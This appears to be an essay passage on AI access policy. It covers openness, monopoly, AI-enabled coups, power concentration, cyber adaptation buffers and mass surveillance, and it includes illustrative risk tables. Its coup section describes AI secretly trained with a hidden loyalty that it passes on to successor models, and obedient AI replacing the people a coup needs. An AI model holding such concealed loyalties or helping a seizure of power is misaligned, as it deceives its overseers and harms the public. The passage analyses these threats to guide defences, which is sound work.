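Openness also allows outsiders to check what developers tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and supporters of openness would apply the same principle to AI models. Some would extend it to governments. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article revealing secrets of the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, whom Bostrom quotes, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment keep producing such weapons unchallenged.

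The remaining argument is about monopoly. In 2023, AI industry leaders signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who control it and use it to gain power and wealth. They thought the rules the industry leaders wanted would strengthen those leaders' position.

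The argument about defenders is convincing for software but much weaker for pathogens, which are harder to defend against. Outside scrutiny doesn't always require open weights, since a developer could let independent researchers examine a model on its own computers. The argument about monopoly is harder to answer, because every restriction leaves somebody with access. Steinhardt's data on past catastrophes also support it, since none of those catastrophes began with a lone attacker and many were the work of large groups under powerful leaders.

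### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. A developer might secretly train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone, and that system might pass its loyalty on to the models it helped build. Or a few people might have sole use of a system far better than any other at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

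Narrow access makes all of these easier, since fewer outsiders can notice a hidden loyalty or match the group's abilities. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing the most powerful capabilities among several independent groups. They also recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties.

A bloodless coup would not reach a threshold based on deaths or economic loss, however long the new regime lasted. Stead and Hobbs propose a definition that would cover it in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Under their definition, AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, the group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a large but temporary lead over its rivals would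 not qualify.

Control of hardware can concentrate power even when the software is open. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the value of AI chips sold in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company with a million chips can run vastly more copies of the same open-weight model than a person with one computer. Stead and Hobbs add that a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

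### Why risk can fall and then rise as access narrows

Narrowing access to a technology lowers the risk of misuse, because fewer people could use it to attack. But it also raises the risk that someone will seize power, because fewer rivals could stop them. The total risk may therefore be lowest at an intermediate level of access.

Suppose that, over a decade, each holder of a very powerful system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse and a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power. Suppose also that every other holder has an independent 80 per cent chance of blocking such an attempt. The table gives the resulting risks for the decade, counting an entrenched seizure of power as a catastrophe. All the figures are invented.

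| Holders | Misuse | Seizure of power | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | Almost zero | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | Almost zero | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost zero | 63% |

On these assumptions, five holders is the safest number. Cutting the number from 1,000 to ten would greatly reduce the risk, but cutting it from five to one would make the risk about nine times as high. If each rival had only a 50 per cent chance of blocking an attempt, the safest number would rise to nine, with a risk of about 1.1 per cent.

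The holders also need to be independent. Five companies that all obeyed the same president would give little protection against that president, and if all five rented their computers from one supplier, the supplier might be able to disable four of them. How the number of holders affects the risk also depends on what the technology does. Nobody could use a single pathogen to run a country, so it is nearly always safer for fewer people or organizations to have the means of making one. General-purpose AI is different because it could help with everything a government does.

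### When a usurper needs fewer people

People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. Autonomous systems that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

Suppose that a coup requires the cooperation of 20 senior people, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of going along. All 20 would cooperate in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). If obedient AI systems replaced 15 of them, the chance would be 17 per cent (0.7⁵). Real decisions are less independent because many people will join whichever side they expect to win, so coups succeed more often than the first figure suggests. This also makes early refusals especially valuable, since they can persuade others that the coup will fail.

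Stead and Hobbs explain how the same change could help a usurper stay in power. Rulers have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and ministers who could turn against them, and on ordinary people's work and military service. If AI replaced all these people, citizens would lose much of their bargaining power. Even a ruler's death might change little if the AI systems kept enforcing the same values.

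Wide access to AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If millions of people had capable assistants but one person controlled the army's drones, that person would still have a great advantage. This danger depends more on who commands the autonomous systems than on how many people can use a chatbot.

### Adaptation buffers and the PHP flaws

Restrictions on access often delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". The cost of matching a given capability keeps falling, so a permanent restriction would require increasingly intrusive control over people and their computers. Toner would rather use the delay to build resilience, the ability to prevent attacks from succeeding and to recover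 from those that do.

For cyberattacks, the buffer seems to be short and shrinking. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also noted that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

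Defenders had much less time in October, when security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to check PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. They found two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

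By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The defenders did well, but we can't tell from one case how much of this was luck.

The outcome of such a race depends on how quickly each side works. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week. If attackers need a week to turn the announcement into a working attack, they will find 50 per cent of the servers still open, compared with 91 per cent if AI lets them do it in a day (0.5^(1/7) ≈ 0.91). Faster attackers therefore shorten the buffer even if no new model appears.

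### Comparing restriction with resilience

Restriction and resilience are most useful together. Suppose that a technology would bring a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe a year once it had spread, and that defences could halve this risk but would take six months to build. A restriction would delay the spread by six months. The risks over the next ten years would be:

| Measure | Risk over ten years |
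|---|---|
| Neither | 18.3% |
| Restriction only | 17.5% |
| Defences only | 10.0% |
| Both | 9.1% |

The delay achieves little by itself because the technology still spreads and the yearly risk stays the same. Delay would matter much more if most of the danger came in the first few months, as it often does with a software flaw. It would also matter more if each month of delay led to better defences. The comparison therefore favours resilience over restriction unless good defences are impossible.

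The same measure can restrict access at one stage and build resilience at another. A DNA supplier that screens its orders restricts access to materials, but it also makes society more resilient to the spread of knowledge, because a person with perfect instructions would still have to pass the screening. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts expected such screening, together with restrictions on AI models, to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI would add.

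### Surveillance as a last resort

Some technologies might be impossible either to restrict or to defend against adequately. Bostrom argues that if almost anyone could destroy a city with common materials, civilisation could survive only if governments could prevent nearly every attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings as they came in and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that this would cost 140 dollars per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

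Bostrom considers such extreme measures because partial ones might achieve little. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would lower the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would require. If the number could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing people would prevent a catastrophe in only about 5 per cent of cases (log₁₀ 2 / 6). The same reasoning applies to a restriction that halved the number of people able to attack.

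Surveillance of everyone would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one person in a million was planning an attack, that the system caught 99 per cent of them, and that it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 8 million innocent people and fewer than 8,000 plotters, or about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, the system would have to flag only a tenth as many innocent people.

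The most serious objection is that the system could make tyranny permanent. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and does not claim that the benefits outweigh it. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone could use the system, and limiting what it reveals to the information needed for each decision. He also argues that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic.

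Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that several harms from AI, including wider access to dangerous weapons and greater concentration of power, could interact and do much more damage together than separately. For example, a series of terrorist attacks could persuade frightened citizens to give a leader powers they would never get back.

Surveillance might even create more attackers. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism drives some people to want civilisation destroyed, so a state that watched everyone could increase the danger it was trying to prevent. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after the violence of China's Cultural Revolution. He would rather map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them,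 and work to deradicalise potential attackers.

A novel is weak evidence about how often this happens. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski grew up in the United States. But the tyranny objection holds even if surveillance creates no new attackers. Suppose the Panopticon removed a 10 per cent chance of devastation over the next century, but carried a 0.2 per cent chance each year that someone would take control of it and rule permanently. The chance of permanent tyranny within the century would be 18 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). The Panopticon would then be worth building only if permanent tyranny were much less bad than devastation.

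Bostrom's safeguards could lower that yearly chance, but they depend on people who are willing to withhold permission. In the past, a government that wanted to watch everyone needed a huge number of informants and officers, some of whom could refuse or expose the surveillance. AI makes the Panopticon practical by replacing most of these people.
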